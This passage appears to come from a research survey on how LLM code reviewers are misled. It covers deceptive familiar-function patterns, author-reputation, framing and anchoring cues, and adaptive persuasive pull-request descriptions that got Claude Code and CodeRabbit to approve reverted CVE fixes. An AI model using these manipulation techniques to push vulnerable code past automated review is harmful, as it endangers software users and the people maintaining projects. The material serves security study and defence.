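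In slides for their conference talk, Bernstein and colleagues attribute the transfer to similar training data, which would give models from different companies the same biases. This is plausible, since companies can train on much the same public code, but the experiment did not vary the training data. The result still matters to companies that hope to catch such errors by asking a second model, because if both models tend to miss the same errors, their agreement is weak evidence that the code is safe.

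The researchers produced the ten patterns without using the 50 test programs, and the same patterns worked across the whole collection. An attacker could therefore reuse a pattern without fitting it to each target.

### Predicting output and finding vulnerabilities

In the main experiment, the researchers asked models to predict a program's output rather than judge its security. Each question had one correct answer, so they could check the responses automatically. Bernstein and colleagues list evading vulnerability scanners and code review among the possible uses, but their August 2025 paper reports no detection rate for vulnerabilities or malware.

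Two other experiments in the paper show how much the task matters. In one, models had to rewrite a program so that it seemed to come from a different developer but behaved the same. The researchers presented this as a defence against plagiarism, since a misled model would produce a broken copy. In the other, models had to summarise a web page from its source code. The researchers had added text that a browser would never display, on an irrelevant subject such as pizza recipes, and a model failed if its summary mentioned that text. This was meant to hinder automated collection of web content.

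| Model | Rewriting, original function | Rewriting, altered function | Web page, original function | Web page, altered function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.1 | 71.9 | 70.8 | 5.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0 | 31.5 | 65.2 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.6 | 45.8 | 60.4 | 15.9 |

The scores are percentages of successful rewrites and summaries. GPT-4o was the worst of the three models at predicting output, with an accuracy of 8.9%, but its success at rewriting fell by only 14 points, much less than that of the other two. Perhaps it copied the altered line into the new version without having to work out what the line did. The 8.9% does not predict GPT-4o's performance even on another task with the same programs, so it should not be read as the share of flaws that GPT-4o would find.

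Models might do better at security review than at output prediction, because a reviewer looks for anything wrong and the altered function is itself wrong. A model could point out that the vowel list lacks a u without working out which branch runs. That comment would be correct, but a developer might treat it as a trivial bug and never look at the code that depends on it. Datadog's reviewer, which looks for hostile intent, could also flag an inserted function as suspicious if it computes prime numbers in a change to a login page. The paper sets out conditions under which people should not notice an alteration, but it does not report a test with human reviewers.

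Models could also do worse when reviewing a large pull request. In the output task, the model sees a short program and has to give a single result, which practically requires tracing the code. A reviewer of a large pull request reads hundreds of lines and has no particular reason to trace one small helper function. A model that misjudges the function even when the whole question depends on it may be no more careful when nobody asks about that function.

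Only a direct test can settle which effect is stronger. Researchers could place a real vulnerability behind a deception pattern, then present the same program with the vulnerability fixed and the pattern left in place. Comparing the detection rate on the vulnerable version with the false positive rate on the fixed one would show whether the model detects the flaw or just flags the function because it looks odd.

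### Reasoning models

The main experiment left out reasoning models because Bernstein and colleagues assumed that companies scanning large amounts of code would choose faster and cheaper models. In an exploratory test, three reasoning models of the time (OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) caught most of the patterns that had misled the other models.

A small number of patterns still worked. The paper describes one, based on a standard routine for raising a number to a power. The routine can also take a modulus, in which case it divides the result by the modulus and returns the remainder. It usually starts by checking whether the caller has supplied a modulus. If so, it replaces the base with the remainder after dividing the base by the modulus; otherwise, it leaves the base unchanged.

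The altered version puts this check on a single line that looks equivalent. But when there is no modulus, the new line divides the base by itself and keeps the remainder, so the routine continues with zero instead of the original number. When the researchers made a branch depend on this routine, the reasoning models' average success rate fell from 100% to 13%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at 20%, and Claude Opus 4.1 was never right.

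Many programmers would probably misread that line too, so the difficulty might come mainly from the syntax rather than from familiarity. The researchers checked this by hand and did not find that the same rewriting worked in other functions, which suggests that the familiar routine plays a part. But this was an informal check of a single pattern, so it provides little evidence about how often reasoning models fail.

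The Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), an academic security conference, published the study in 2026, and the published version's abstract now describes the attack as effective against "basic and reasoning models". According to the February 2026 slides by Bernstein and colleagues, patterns made with GPT-4o work poorly against strong reasoning models, but patterns made with a reasoning model such as o3 mislead both basic and reasoning models. The next table compares the results. The reasoning models in its last row are o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 with extended thinking.

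| Source of the patterns | Models tested | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 89.1% | 16.7% |
| A reasoning model | Basic | 89.1% | 14.0% |
| A reasoning model | Reasoning | 97.8% | 29.0% |

The reasoning models' early success depended partly on where the patterns came from. The first patterns exploited GPT-4o's mistakes, and a stronger model doesn't make all of them. When the researchers used a reasoning model to produce patterns, reasoning models also failed in most cases. They still scored 29.0%, against 14.0% for the basic models, so reasoning gives some protection. The slides don't include a score for reasoning models with the original function, which makes it harder to judge how much of the fall comes from the alteration.

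In a test closer to daily use, described in the same slides, the researchers tried the attack on the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot (running GPT-5) in 50 of the most popular projects on GitHub. They report a success rate of up to 97%, even though the assistants could have run the code to check it. That figure is the best result, not the average, and the slides do not explain what counted as a success. This finding is the most worrying for companies that use such tools, but it also has the least supporting detail.

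### What is known about newer models

Newer models have superseded all the models tested, and no independent group appears to have replicated the attack on models released in 2026. Promptfoo's *Familiar Pattern Analysis Hijack* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of language model weaknesses, lists independent reproduction as undocumented. The evidence for the attack therefore comes from one research group. The core result should be easy to check, because anyone can run an altered function and compare its output with a model's prediction.

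A replication would need new patterns. Bernstein and colleagues put their samples online and sent examples to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies in August 2025, so developers may since have trained newer models on them. Even if they haven't, the reasoning-model results show that patterns chosen against an older model can make a stronger one look safer than it is. A low success rate for the old examples would be weak evidence that the problem is fixed. The two defenses could also perform differently with current models. The researchers' warning prompt left average accuracy at 16.7%, while running the code reveals the true result but takes more resources.

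## Author names, task wording and earlier verdicts

The tests of familiar functions changed only a detail in the code. Shahriar and colleagues kept the code fixed and changed only the sentence or two that introduced it, for instance by naming a different kind of author. They also asked models directly for a security verdict, whereas the earlier experiment mostly asked them to predict a program's output.

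The researchers took 435 pairs of vulnerable and patched C and C++ code from the PrimeVul collection. They also took 1,242 vulnerable Java functions and 970 vulnerable Python functions from CleanVul, which has no patched versions, so they could report false positive rates only for C and C++. Of the eight models, five were open for anyone to download (LLaMA 4 Maverick, LLaMA 3.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Coder Next and Mistral Small 3) and three were commercial (GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

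### Three effects in two versions each

All three effects come from research on human judgement. In the halo effect, a good or bad impression of someone in one respect affects judgements about other things. The framing effect here is the influence of how the request words the task. In anchoring, an earlier piece of information pulls a later judgement towards it. In a classic experiment, people who first saw the number 65 estimated that African countries made up 45% of the United Nations, while people who saw 10 estimated 25%.

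The researchers wrote two versions of each effect so that no result would depend on a single wording. Each version had a reassuring and an alarming form.

| Effect | Reassuring form | Alarming form |
|---|---|---|
| Halo, security reputation | A principal security engineer, formerly of Google's Project Zero, wrote the code | A newly hired junior developer wrote it |
| Halo, general reputation | A long-time contributor known for efficient code wrote it | A first-time contributor, once rejected for inefficient code, wrote it |
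| Framing, consequences | Recognising safe code avoids needless delays | Missing vulnerable code can lead to a damaging breach |
| Framing, task | Confirm that the code follows security guidelines | Look for violations of the guidelines |
| Anchoring, explicit | An automated analysis marked the code safe | The analysis marked it vulnerable |
| Anchoring, implicit | The code passed its pre-merge checks | The code did not pass them |

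A neutral request, which only asked whether the code was safe or vulnerable, served as the baseline.

### Measuring susceptibility

Write C⁺ for the reassuring context, C⁻ for the alarming one and S for a piece of code. As before, f returns 1 for "vulnerable". A model is susceptible to an effect if

Pr[f(C⁺, S) = 1] − Pr[f(C⁻, S) = 1] ≠ 0,

where Pr is the share of code samples that the model flags. Taken literally, a single changed verdict would satisfy this definition, so the researchers also tested whether each difference was larger than chance would explain. Of the 144 differences in detection rate, 133 were.

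The measure used to compare models was the size of the gap between detection rates under the alarming and reassuring contexts, divided by the model's neutral detection rate. For example, LLaMA 3.3 detected 52.2% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions under the neutral request, 10.6% when the request mentioned needless delays, and 45.5% when it mentioned a breach. The gap is 34.9 points, or 67% of the neutral rate.

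The next table averages this measure over the three languages and both versions of each effect. The figures for individual models are calculated from the study's published detection rates.

| Effect | Average of eight models | Most susceptible | Least susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 33.2% | Qwen3 Coder, 59% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17% |
| Anchoring | 23.5% | DeepSeek V3.1, 51% | GPT 5.2, 6.5% |
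| Halo | 18.4% | LLaMA 3.3, 40% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.6% |

Dividing by the neutral rate makes models that flag less look more susceptible. With explicit anchors in C and C++, Claude's detection rate moved by 28 points and DeepSeek's by 25. But DeepSeek's neutral rate was 33% and Claude's was 73%, so DeepSeek's relative gap is twice as large. On average, the open models were still about six times as susceptible to halo effects, 2.4 times as susceptible to anchoring and 1.7 times as susceptible to framing.

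### Author names

All five open models flagged more code when the author had the worse reputation. In C and C++, the average gap was 18 points for the security reputations and 24 points for the general ones, even though a contributor's record of writing efficient code has little to do with security.

With the security reputations, most of the gap came from the reassuring description. Naming the principal engineer lowered the detection rates of the two LLaMA models, DeepSeek and Mistral to 7 to 18 points below neutral, while naming the junior developer raised them by no more than 6 points. Qwen, by contrast, detected 39% of the flaws when the request named no author, 64% when it named the efficient long-time contributor and 75% when it named the rejected newcomer. Any mention of an author made Qwen flag more, so the "reassuring" description lowered detection only relative to the newcomer's.

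Claude and GPT sometimes reacted in the opposite direction. GPT flagged more code from the principal engineer than from the junior developer in all three languages, by 3 to 5 points. Claude did so by 10 points in Java and 6 in Python, but its gap in C and C++ was within chance. Shahriar and colleagues attribute that near-zero gap to opposing influences cancelling out, because 12 vulnerable functions changed verdict in the expected direction and 15 in the other, but ordinary variation between runs could also produce this pattern. When they repeated the C and C++ tests on a smaller sample, neither model's halo gap was distinguishable from zero.

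The earlier study *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) added a comment to programming solutions, presenting the author as an expert or a beginner, and asked models whether the solutions were correct. In four languages, the beginner comment made GPT-4o more likely to answer "incorrect". The model's accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points on correct solutions and rose by 4 to 8 on incorrect ones. The expert comment had a smaller and less consistent effect.

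Professional programmers show the bias too. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. The engineers rated the same code lower in quality, readability and security when its author was labelled as junior rather than principal, although they left about as many comments either way. This fits the suggestion that models pick up human biases from human-written text, but people and models could show the same bias for different reasons.

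In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) gave two models 165 conference papers with the authors' affiliations hidden, prestigious or obscure, and the average scores hardly changed. But the models also gave nearly the same scores to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected as to papers they had clearly accepted. The result is weak evidence of impartiality, because a model that barely responds to a paper's quality may also barely respond to its author.

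### Task wording

Framing was the only effect that moved all eight models in the expected direction. It was also the strongest effect for every model except DeepSeek, for which anchoring was slightly stronger.

The sentence about needless delays lowered detection by an average of 25 points in C and C++, while the warning about a breach left it almost unchanged. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate a security review with preventing breaches, so the warning adds little, whereas avoiding delays is an unusual consideration. With the task wording, the alarming form had the larger effect. Asking the model to look for violations raised detection by 16 points, and asking it to confirm compliance lowered detection by less than 4.

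A company usually writes the task instruction itself, so the finding matters even when nobody attacks the system. Two companies could use the same model on the same code and get quite different detection rates because one asked it to confirm compliance and the other to find violations. Alexopoulos and colleagues showed that contributors can also add their own framing through a pull request's metadata.

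### Earlier verdicts

Six of the eight models flagged more code after an earlier "vulnerable" verdict than after a "safe" one. The exceptions were GPT and, for explicit verdicts only, Mistral.

An explicit earlier verdict of "vulnerable" lowered GPT's detection rate in C and C++ by 9 points, and a verdict of "safe" left it almost unchanged. Mistral's detection rate was 9 points lower after "vulnerable" than after "safe". But when the context included only a pass or fail result from the code's checks, Mistral's rate was 22 points higher after a fail than after a pass, as expected. The same reversal appeared in Java and Python, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the study does not explain it.

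For most of the models that reacted as expected, an explicit "safe" had much more effect than a statement that the code had passed its checks. The alarming anchors had about the same effect in either form. All the anchors gave only an overall result, whereas a tool report that makes a false claim about a specific operation gives a reviewer something to check against the code.

Anchoring may depend on the type of judgement. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, and in one condition added a random earlier score that was always below the pass mark of 4. Seven models gave lower scores as a result. The average drop was about 0.3 points for summaries, factual answers and creative writing, but only 0.05 for code reviews. The small effect on code reviews may not contradict the large anchoring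 effects on vulnerability verdicts, because only five of the texts were code reviews and rating the general quality of a text is a different task from deciding whether a function has a flaw. A small change in the model's assessment can also flip a yes-or-no verdict if the case is close.

### Flaws that take reasoning to find

Shahriar and colleagues divided the 14 most common types of flaw in PrimeVul into two groups. A model can often recognise flaws in the first group from how the code looks, such as copying data into a fixed-size block without checking the data's length. Finding flaws in the second group requires tracking values or the program's state, as with division by a number that can become zero.

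| Version of the context | Gap, reasoning needed | Gap, surface signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halo | 17.0 points | 8.6 points | 2.0 |
| Anchoring | 16.8 points | 10.5 points | 1.6 |
| Framing, task | 23.2 points | 18.0 points | 1.3 |
| Framing, consequences | 25.7 points | 24.8 points | 1.0 |

According to the researchers, this happens because a model is less certain about flaws without obvious signs, so a small influence from the context is enough to change its verdict. The last row is an exception, because the sentence about delays kept models from reporting even the flaws they normally find easily.

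Part of the difference arises simply because an alarming context had less room to raise detection of flaws with surface signs. Under the neutral request, four of the models together already detected 91% of these flaws, against 79% of the others. The grouping seems reasonable, since the two researchers who sorted the flaws agreed on 13 of the 14 types. But some types had only about ten samples, so a single changed verdict moves their detection rate by about ten points.

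### Readier to flag, no better at telling code apart

On the PrimeVul pairs, LLaMA 3.3 flagged 123 of the 435 vulnerable functions and 100 of the 435 patched ones when told that an earlier analysis had marked the code safe. When told that the analysis had marked it vulnerable, the model flagged 301 of the vulnerable functions and 294 of the patched ones. It caught 178 more flaws but also raised 194 more false positives, so precision fell from 55% to 51%.

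The same pattern held across all eight models and all six versions of the context. The false positive rate rose by about one point for each point the detection rate rose (slope 0.994, correlation 0.965). Precision stayed between 49% and 55% in nearly all the halo and anchoring tests and varied somewhat more under framing. Detection rose by more than false positives in only 14 of the 48 combinations of model and context, and the difference was never more than 4 points. None of the 14 involved a commercial model.

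Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two things that a verdict depends on. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, give the formulas. If H is the detection rate and FA the false positive rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)],

where z converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination. The criterion c measures how much it takes for the model to flag something, so a lower c means that it flags more readily. For LLaMA 3.3, changing the earlier verdict from "safe" to "vulnerable" moves c from 0.66 to −0.48, while d′ goes from 0.16 to 0.05. The model flags far more readily, and its discrimination is poor in both cases.

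Even under the neutral request, the models could barely tell the two versions apart. The difference between detection and false positives ranged from about −1 point for Mistral to 12 for Gemini. A model that can't tell the versions apart will flag both more often or both less often, whatever the context. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, found the same weakness in a larger test with one fixed, neutral prompt. For 37 of 68 models, the number of pairs judged correctly was not reliably higher than the number judged exactly the wrong way round. GPT 5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of the pairs. Precision therefore stayed flat partly because models do poorly on this kind of test, which left little ability for context to improve or damage.

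Where a model could tell vulnerable code from patched code, context may have made it worse at doing so. With a neutral request, Claude's flag rate was about 10 points higher for vulnerable functions than for patched ones. The gap fell below 5 points when the request named either the principal engineer or the junior developer. Both labels made Claude flag more functions of both kinds, but most of the added flags were on patched code.

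In their own experiment, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) and measured refusals instead of security verdicts. The models could tell the two kinds of request apart, with an average d′ between 2.2 and 2.5 for each type of prompt. The type of prompt still affected the criterion much more than discrimination, and all 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. So the pattern isn't confined to tasks that models do badly. The set included newer commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but they were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

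### Bias or sensible use of information

Some of the added context could be useful. If junior developers do write more flawed code, a reviewer who is unsure about a function should be somewhat more willing to flag it when a junior developer wrote it.

Shahriar and colleagues still call the effect a bias, for two reasons. First, closer inspection of harmless code would find nothing wrong, so it shouldn't raise the false positive rate. Second, a reassuring label doesn't remove a flaw, yet models shown such a label missed flaws they had detected without it.

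These arguments show that the models did not inspect the code more closely. They are weaker evidence that the models were irrational, because a reviewer who can't settle a case from the code has to rely on what is likely, and would also make more false positives after a warning and miss more flaws after a reassurance. The sentences about consequences raise a similar problem, since one mentions the consequences of false alarms and the other those of missed flaws, and it can be sensible to adjust a threshold to the consequences of each error.

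*Represented but misread* (2026) tested models that judged whether a text was AI-written. Stating a higher share of AI texts moved the criterion in all 14 comparisons where the model was not already giving one answer to nearly everything, while d′ changed reliably in only three. Responding to the stated share is reasonable, but after the later stages of training, five of six model families gave it too much weight.

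The reactions in the wrong direction are better evidence that the models are doing something other than sensible inference. An earlier finding of "vulnerable" made GPT flag code less often, and praise for the author made Qwen flag code more often than no information about the author did. It is hard to see a good reason for either. Even a sensible adjustment is risky if the person who submits the code also controls the information about its author and earlier checks.

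### New verdicts with the wrong reason

The researchers read the explanations to check whether a model that correctly flagged a function after a change of context had found the flaw. In nine cases, GPT called a vulnerable function safe under the neutral request and under the junior developer's name, but vulnerable under the principal engineer's name. Its explanation identified the real flaw in two of the nine cases, was partly right in two and was wrong in five.

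One of the functions assumes that a saved machine-learning model has no duplicate attribute names, and the program crashes if there are any. GPT instead reported that a pointer might refer to memory no longer in use, a problem the code did not have. The verdict still counts as a detection, but a developer who followed the explanation would find no memory error and might well dismiss the warning.

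Shahriar and colleagues write that all eight models made such errors, but they give counts only for these nine cases.

### The simulated scanner

The researchers also built a simulated code scanner that received pull-request metadata with the code. They forged metadata that combined all three reassuring effects and added it to vulnerable functions that each model had flagged without it. They then measured the share of these detections that changed to "safe".

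LLaMA 3.3 lost 97% of its earlier detections, and the other open models lost between 75% and 93%. Among the commercial models, Gemini lost 45%, GPT 33% and Claude 16%. Framing alone made Claude lose 33%, more than the combination did. Instructions to ignore the metadata did not reliably prevent the losses.

The original verdicts came from requests with no metadata, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the forged claims from that of placing code in an ordinary pull request. A control with plain, truthful metadata would do so. The open models' losses are so large that they would probably remain with such a control, but Claude's 16% could change. The experiment was also run in a local simulation rather than on a live product.

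### Ten-word explanations and other limits

The required answer format may have made the models more dependent on context. Each model had to return only a yes-or-no verdict, a line number, a confidence level and an explanation of at most ten words, in that order. A model that doesn't reason in a hidden stage first therefore has to give its verdict before writing any analysis that could inform it. Ten words also leave little room for a second concern, so a model that had detected the real flaw might have reported a different one.

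Having a model reason before it answers might reduce these effects. But when Kapetanovic and colleagues had a model reason step by step on one scoring task, the anchoring effect did not shrink.

The models also judged isolated functions in a single turn. They could not open other files, run the code or find out what called the function. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite earlier work which found that many functions in such collections are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, so some verdicts required information the models did not have. A reviewer with access to the whole project could settle more cases from the code and might rely less on the author's name. But it would also read more metadata, and the study did not test whether the extra code or the extra metadata would matter more.

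## Pull-request descriptions in automated code review

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos and colleagues, first posted in March 2026) includes a version of each pull request without forged claims, a control missing from Shahriar and colleagues' test with a simulated scanner. It also tests the review software and settings that real projects use. The same study circulates as *Measuring and Exploiting Contextual Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), and some figures differ between versions.

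The researchers began with a controlled experiment in which they told models that a file was secure or vulnerable. They then tried to get automated reviewers to approve pull requests that brought back known vulnerabilities.

### Telling a model that a file is secure

The controlled experiment used 497 files from CrossVul, 247 vulnerable and 250 patched. The flaws were of four kinds: cross-site scripting (a web page runs an attacker's code), SQL injection (an attacker's input changes a database query), reading outside a block of memory, and writing outside one.

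Six models judged every file under five wordings, for a total of 14,910 queries. One wording was neutral, two suggested that the code was vulnerable, and two suggested that it was secure. In each pair, one wording was a hint and the other was a firm statement that a particular type of flaw was present or absent.

The firm assurance lowered the detection rate of all six models. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 97.2% to 3.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 97.4% to 75.5% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 95.7% to 88.8%. The table shows the percentage of files flagged and includes patched files for the four older models.

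| Model | Neutral, vulnerable | Neutral, patched | Called secure, vulnerable | Called secure, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2 | 96.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4 | 68.4 | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8 | 95.2 | 53.8 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5 | 92.8 | 79.4 | 66.4 |

GPT-4o-mini barely distinguished vulnerable files from patched ones under either wording. Its detection rate exceeded its false positive rate by 0.4 points under the neutral wording and by 1.6 points after the assurance. The model went from flagging nearly all files to flagging nearly none, with only nine vulnerable files and five patched ones flagged after the assurance. In signal detection theory terms, the criterion c moved from about −1.9 to 1.9, while d′ stayed close to zero.

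For Gemini, by contrast, the gap between its two rates grew from 2.7 to 13 points. Sonnet 4.5's gap also grew in an earlier version of the study, from 1.7 to 17.8 points. The gaps were small at first partly because a model that flags over 90% of all files has little room to show a difference between them. The assurance may also have helped widen them, since the model can learn what to look for from a sentence that denies a particular type of flaw. But d′ rose only from about 0.2 to 0.4 for Gemini and to 0.5 for Sonnet, which is still poor.

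A mere hint that the code was secure had much less effect on most models. It lowered detection by 23 points for GPT-4o-mini and 54 for Haiku, but by less than 2 points for DeepSeek, Gemini and Sonnet. Suggesting that the code was vulnerable changed little, and an earlier version of the study presents this asymmetry as a separate finding. But a model that already flags 97% of the vulnerable files can gain at most 3 points, so much of the asymmetry comes from the high starting point. Haiku, which started lower, gained 15 points from the firm warning. It lost 25 points from the hint that something might be wrong, and the study doesn't explain why.

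### Which detections disappeared

Flagging a vulnerable file helps a developer only if the model has found the actual flaw. For the four older models, the researchers compared the explanation given for each flagged vulnerable file with the real fix. Under the neutral wording, between 58% and 71% of the explanations were wrong. The next table gives the share of all vulnerable files in which the model named the real flaw.

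| Model | Neutral | Called secure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 32.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.5% | 36.8% |

With the assurance, GPT-4o-mini and Haiku stopped finding most of the flaws they had found before. The drop in DeepSeek's detection rate overstates the effect. The rate fell by 43 points, but correct findings fell by less than 4, so most of the flags that disappeared had pointed to something other than the known flaw.

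The two newer Claude models may have lost nothing by this measure. The share of Opus's explanations that named the real flaw rose from 54.0% under the neutral wording to 61.5% after the assurance, and Sonnet's rose from 42.4% to 58.5%. Multiplying these shares by the detection rates gives correct findings in about 52% of the vulnerable files under the neutral wording and 55% after the assurance for Opus, and 41% and 44% for Sonnet. The small increases may again have occurred because the assurance named the type of flaw. Still, Sonnet's 22-point drop in detection does not mean that it missed an additional 22% of the known flaws.

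When the researchers checked a small sample of Opus's alerts on patched files by hand, 57.5% were real bugs unrelated to the fix. If that share held for all the alerts on these files, Opus would have raised a mistaken alert on about 37% of them, not 88%. Its low discrimination score is therefore partly due to the labels, which count a file as safe once developers have fixed one particular flaw.

The older models made cruder mistakes. In 160 false positives that the researchers examined, some models flagged functions known to be risky, such as those that copy memory, despite a length check beside them. Others treated every variable as if it held text from an outsider. GPT-4o-mini flagged one file because it did not recognise the project's own macro for checking limits. These errors are consistent with a learned shortcut, in which a model responds to a familiar sign of danger instead of following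 the data.

All of this concerns the wording of the instruction, which an outside attacker usually can't change. An attacker can write a pull request's title, description, commit messages and code comments, but this text may influence the automated reviewer less than its instructions do.

### Bringing back vulnerabilities that developers had fixed

For the second part of the study, Alexopoulos and colleagues undid the fixes for 33 CVEs from 20 open-source projects. The projects had between 314 and about 71,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. Seventeen of the CVEs came from projects that use Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to review pull requests, and 16 from projects that use CodeRabbit, a commercial review service.

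Reversing a fix takes an attacker little effort, because the vulnerable code already exists and a working exploit may too. It should also be fairly easy for the defender to catch, because the project's history contains the original fix, often with an explanation of why it was necessary, and an agent such as Claude Code can search that history. A reviewer that misses a reversed fix is unlikely to do better with a new, undocumented flaw.

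The researchers worked on isolated copies of the projects. For Claude Code, they took the review instructions from each project's public configuration and ran them locally. The agent could read files, inspect the project's history and search the web, but it could not run the project's code. The researchers counted a review as an approval if it raised no security concerns or only minor ones.

As a control, the researchers first submitted each reversal without any text meant to influence the reviewer. Claude Code approved one of its 17, and CodeRabbit approved three of its 16. They attribute these four approvals to the vulnerabilities themselves, not to bias. The tools rejected the other 29, so both could usually recognise these vulnerabilities when the submission contained no such text.

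### Fixed templates

One kind of attack added a template statement to the pull request, such as a claim that its author was an authority or that the code was correct. The researchers adapted the templates from comments that Moon and colleagues had added to programming solutions. They ran 264 tests, eight for each vulnerability. The templates failed and sometimes backfired, because the blunt attempt to influence the review made the reviewer suspicious.

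This seems to conflict with the effects of author names that Shahriar and colleagues measured. But the models they tested saw only isolated functions, and Claude sometimes reacted in the opposite direction. A reviewer that reads the change, opens other files and writes out its reasons can also base its judgment on more than the author's reputation.

Fixed text did better against an older reviewer. An earlier version of the study describes a test with 34 vulnerable files that all four of the older models had missed after the firm assurance. The researchers presented each reversal of a fix as a security improvement and asked GitHub Copilot, running a GPT-4 model, to review it. Copilot recommended merging in six cases, gave mixed advice in six and rejected 22. Many of the fixes were subtle, such as changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", so their removal is easy to present as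 cleanup.

Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) tested fixed descriptions on a larger scale in *SEVRA-BENCH*. They also reversed real security fixes, then presented the same code changes with 15 kinds of misleading story, such as a claim that the change repaired a bug or that a colleague had already approved it. Eight review agents judged about 1,000 of these pull requests, each in a single attempt.

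Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more of the pull requests under every story. The weaker agents rejected less than 40% under the most effective stories. Opus 4.7 explicitly called the pull request a manipulation attempt in about a quarter of its reviews, and no other agent did so in more than 10%. This is consistent with the suspicion that Alexopoulos and colleagues saw.

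Melo and colleagues kept only pull requests that at least one of two cheap models had approved, so the benchmark is harder than a random sample and puts those two models at a disadvantage. All the pull requests are malicious, so the rejection rates do not show how well a model distinguishes malicious pull requests from harmless ones.

### Descriptions revised after each rejection

In the adaptive attack, a language model wrote an argument for approving the specific change. After each rejection, it revised the text in response to the reviewer's objections, up to ten times. The vulnerable code stayed the same. The table shows how many pull requests the reviewers had approved by each stage.

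| Version of the pull request | Claude Code, of 17 | CodeRabbit, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reversal, no persuasive text | 1 | 3 |
| First persuasive description | 8 | 7 |
| After revision | 17 | 15 |

Of the 32 approvals in 33 cases, four did not depend on the persuasive text. In the other 29 cases, the text changed 28 verdicts from rejection to approval (all 16 for Claude Code and 12 of 13 for CodeRabbit). Removing all the metadata restored the rejection in all 28, which shows that the persuasive text was responsible.

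The table also shows that 15 pull requests passed with the first description. At most four of these had passed without persuasion, so at least 11 verdicts changed before the attacker received any feedback. In those cases, the important difference from the templates was that the description discussed the pull request's specific changes.

For the remaining cases, revision might have worked only because it gave the attacker more attempts. A reviewer's answers vary from run to run, so an attacker who keeps submitting may eventually get an approval. The researchers tested this with the 17 pull requests that had failed with the first description and later passed. They generated ten new descriptions for each, without showing the attacker's model the reviewer's objections. At least one new description passed in seven of the 17 cases, four for Claude Code and three for CodeRabbit. Only 13 of the 90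 attempts against Claude Code and 3 of the 80 against CodeRabbit succeeded.

More attempts therefore explain some, but not most, of the success. The comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers chose cases in which revision had worked. But revision failed in only one of the 18 cases where the first description was not enough, so this selection can't account for much.

An attacker can do all of this in private. The review instructions for Claude Code are often public because they are in the project's own files, and anyone can copy an open-source project and run the same kind of review on the copy. The real reviewer sees only the final version and has one chance to reject it.

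### Why arguments about the code worked

If a pull request removes a check on who may read certain records, its description can address a reviewer's objection with a false claim that another part of the program already enforces the limit. The reviewer has to trace the program to find out that the claim is false. A statement about the author's standing doesn't address the objection, because the check is missing no matter who wrote the change.

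The attack on Strapi, a popular system for managing website content, removed the validation that had fixed CVE-2024-56143. That validation kept users from reaching private data through a query setting. The revised description contained a formal-looking proof that the validation was unnecessary. According to the proof, extra search conditions can never reveal anything beyond what a user may access, because they can only reduce the set of records the user sees. This reasoning is sound for sets, but the proof relied on access control working regardless of the query, which the removed validation had ensured. The reviewer called the change provably secure and gave it 10 out of 10 for security.

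A human expert might also take a moment to find the gap in such a proof. But the amount of argument the description used to justify deleting a small safety check should have raised questions, and the reviewer instead counted it in the change's favour.

Melo and colleagues found a similar weakness in their agents. Claims often failed to mislead an agent when it could compare them with the changed lines. For instance, agents noticed when some descriptions listed about ten harmless edits that did not appear in the change. Claims that depended on the rest of the project or on outside events misled agents more effectively. The agents often noticed that a check had been removed, repeated the author's explanation that something else did the same job, and approved the change without looking for the replacement.

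Their results also complicate the idea that credentials don't work. A supposed earlier approval was one of the most effective stories, even though it gives no information about what the code does. GLM-5 approved dangerous changes under this story, but rejected over 80% of the same changes when they came with other stories. Unlike a general claim of expertise, though, an earlier approval gives a reason for the specific change. The team had supposedly discussed the missing check and decided to remove it, and the agent had no way to consult this invented discussion. The descriptions were also written for each change, whereas the templates were generic.

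A reviewer that looks for evidence in the code can still be misled if its search is shallow. In one of the CodeRabbit cases, to check whether a web page made two fields safe before displaying them, the reviewer searched the file for the name of the function that does this. The attacker's revision had put that name in a comment. CodeRabbit treated the match as proof that the function ran and withdrew its objection, although the program still displayed the fields unprotected.

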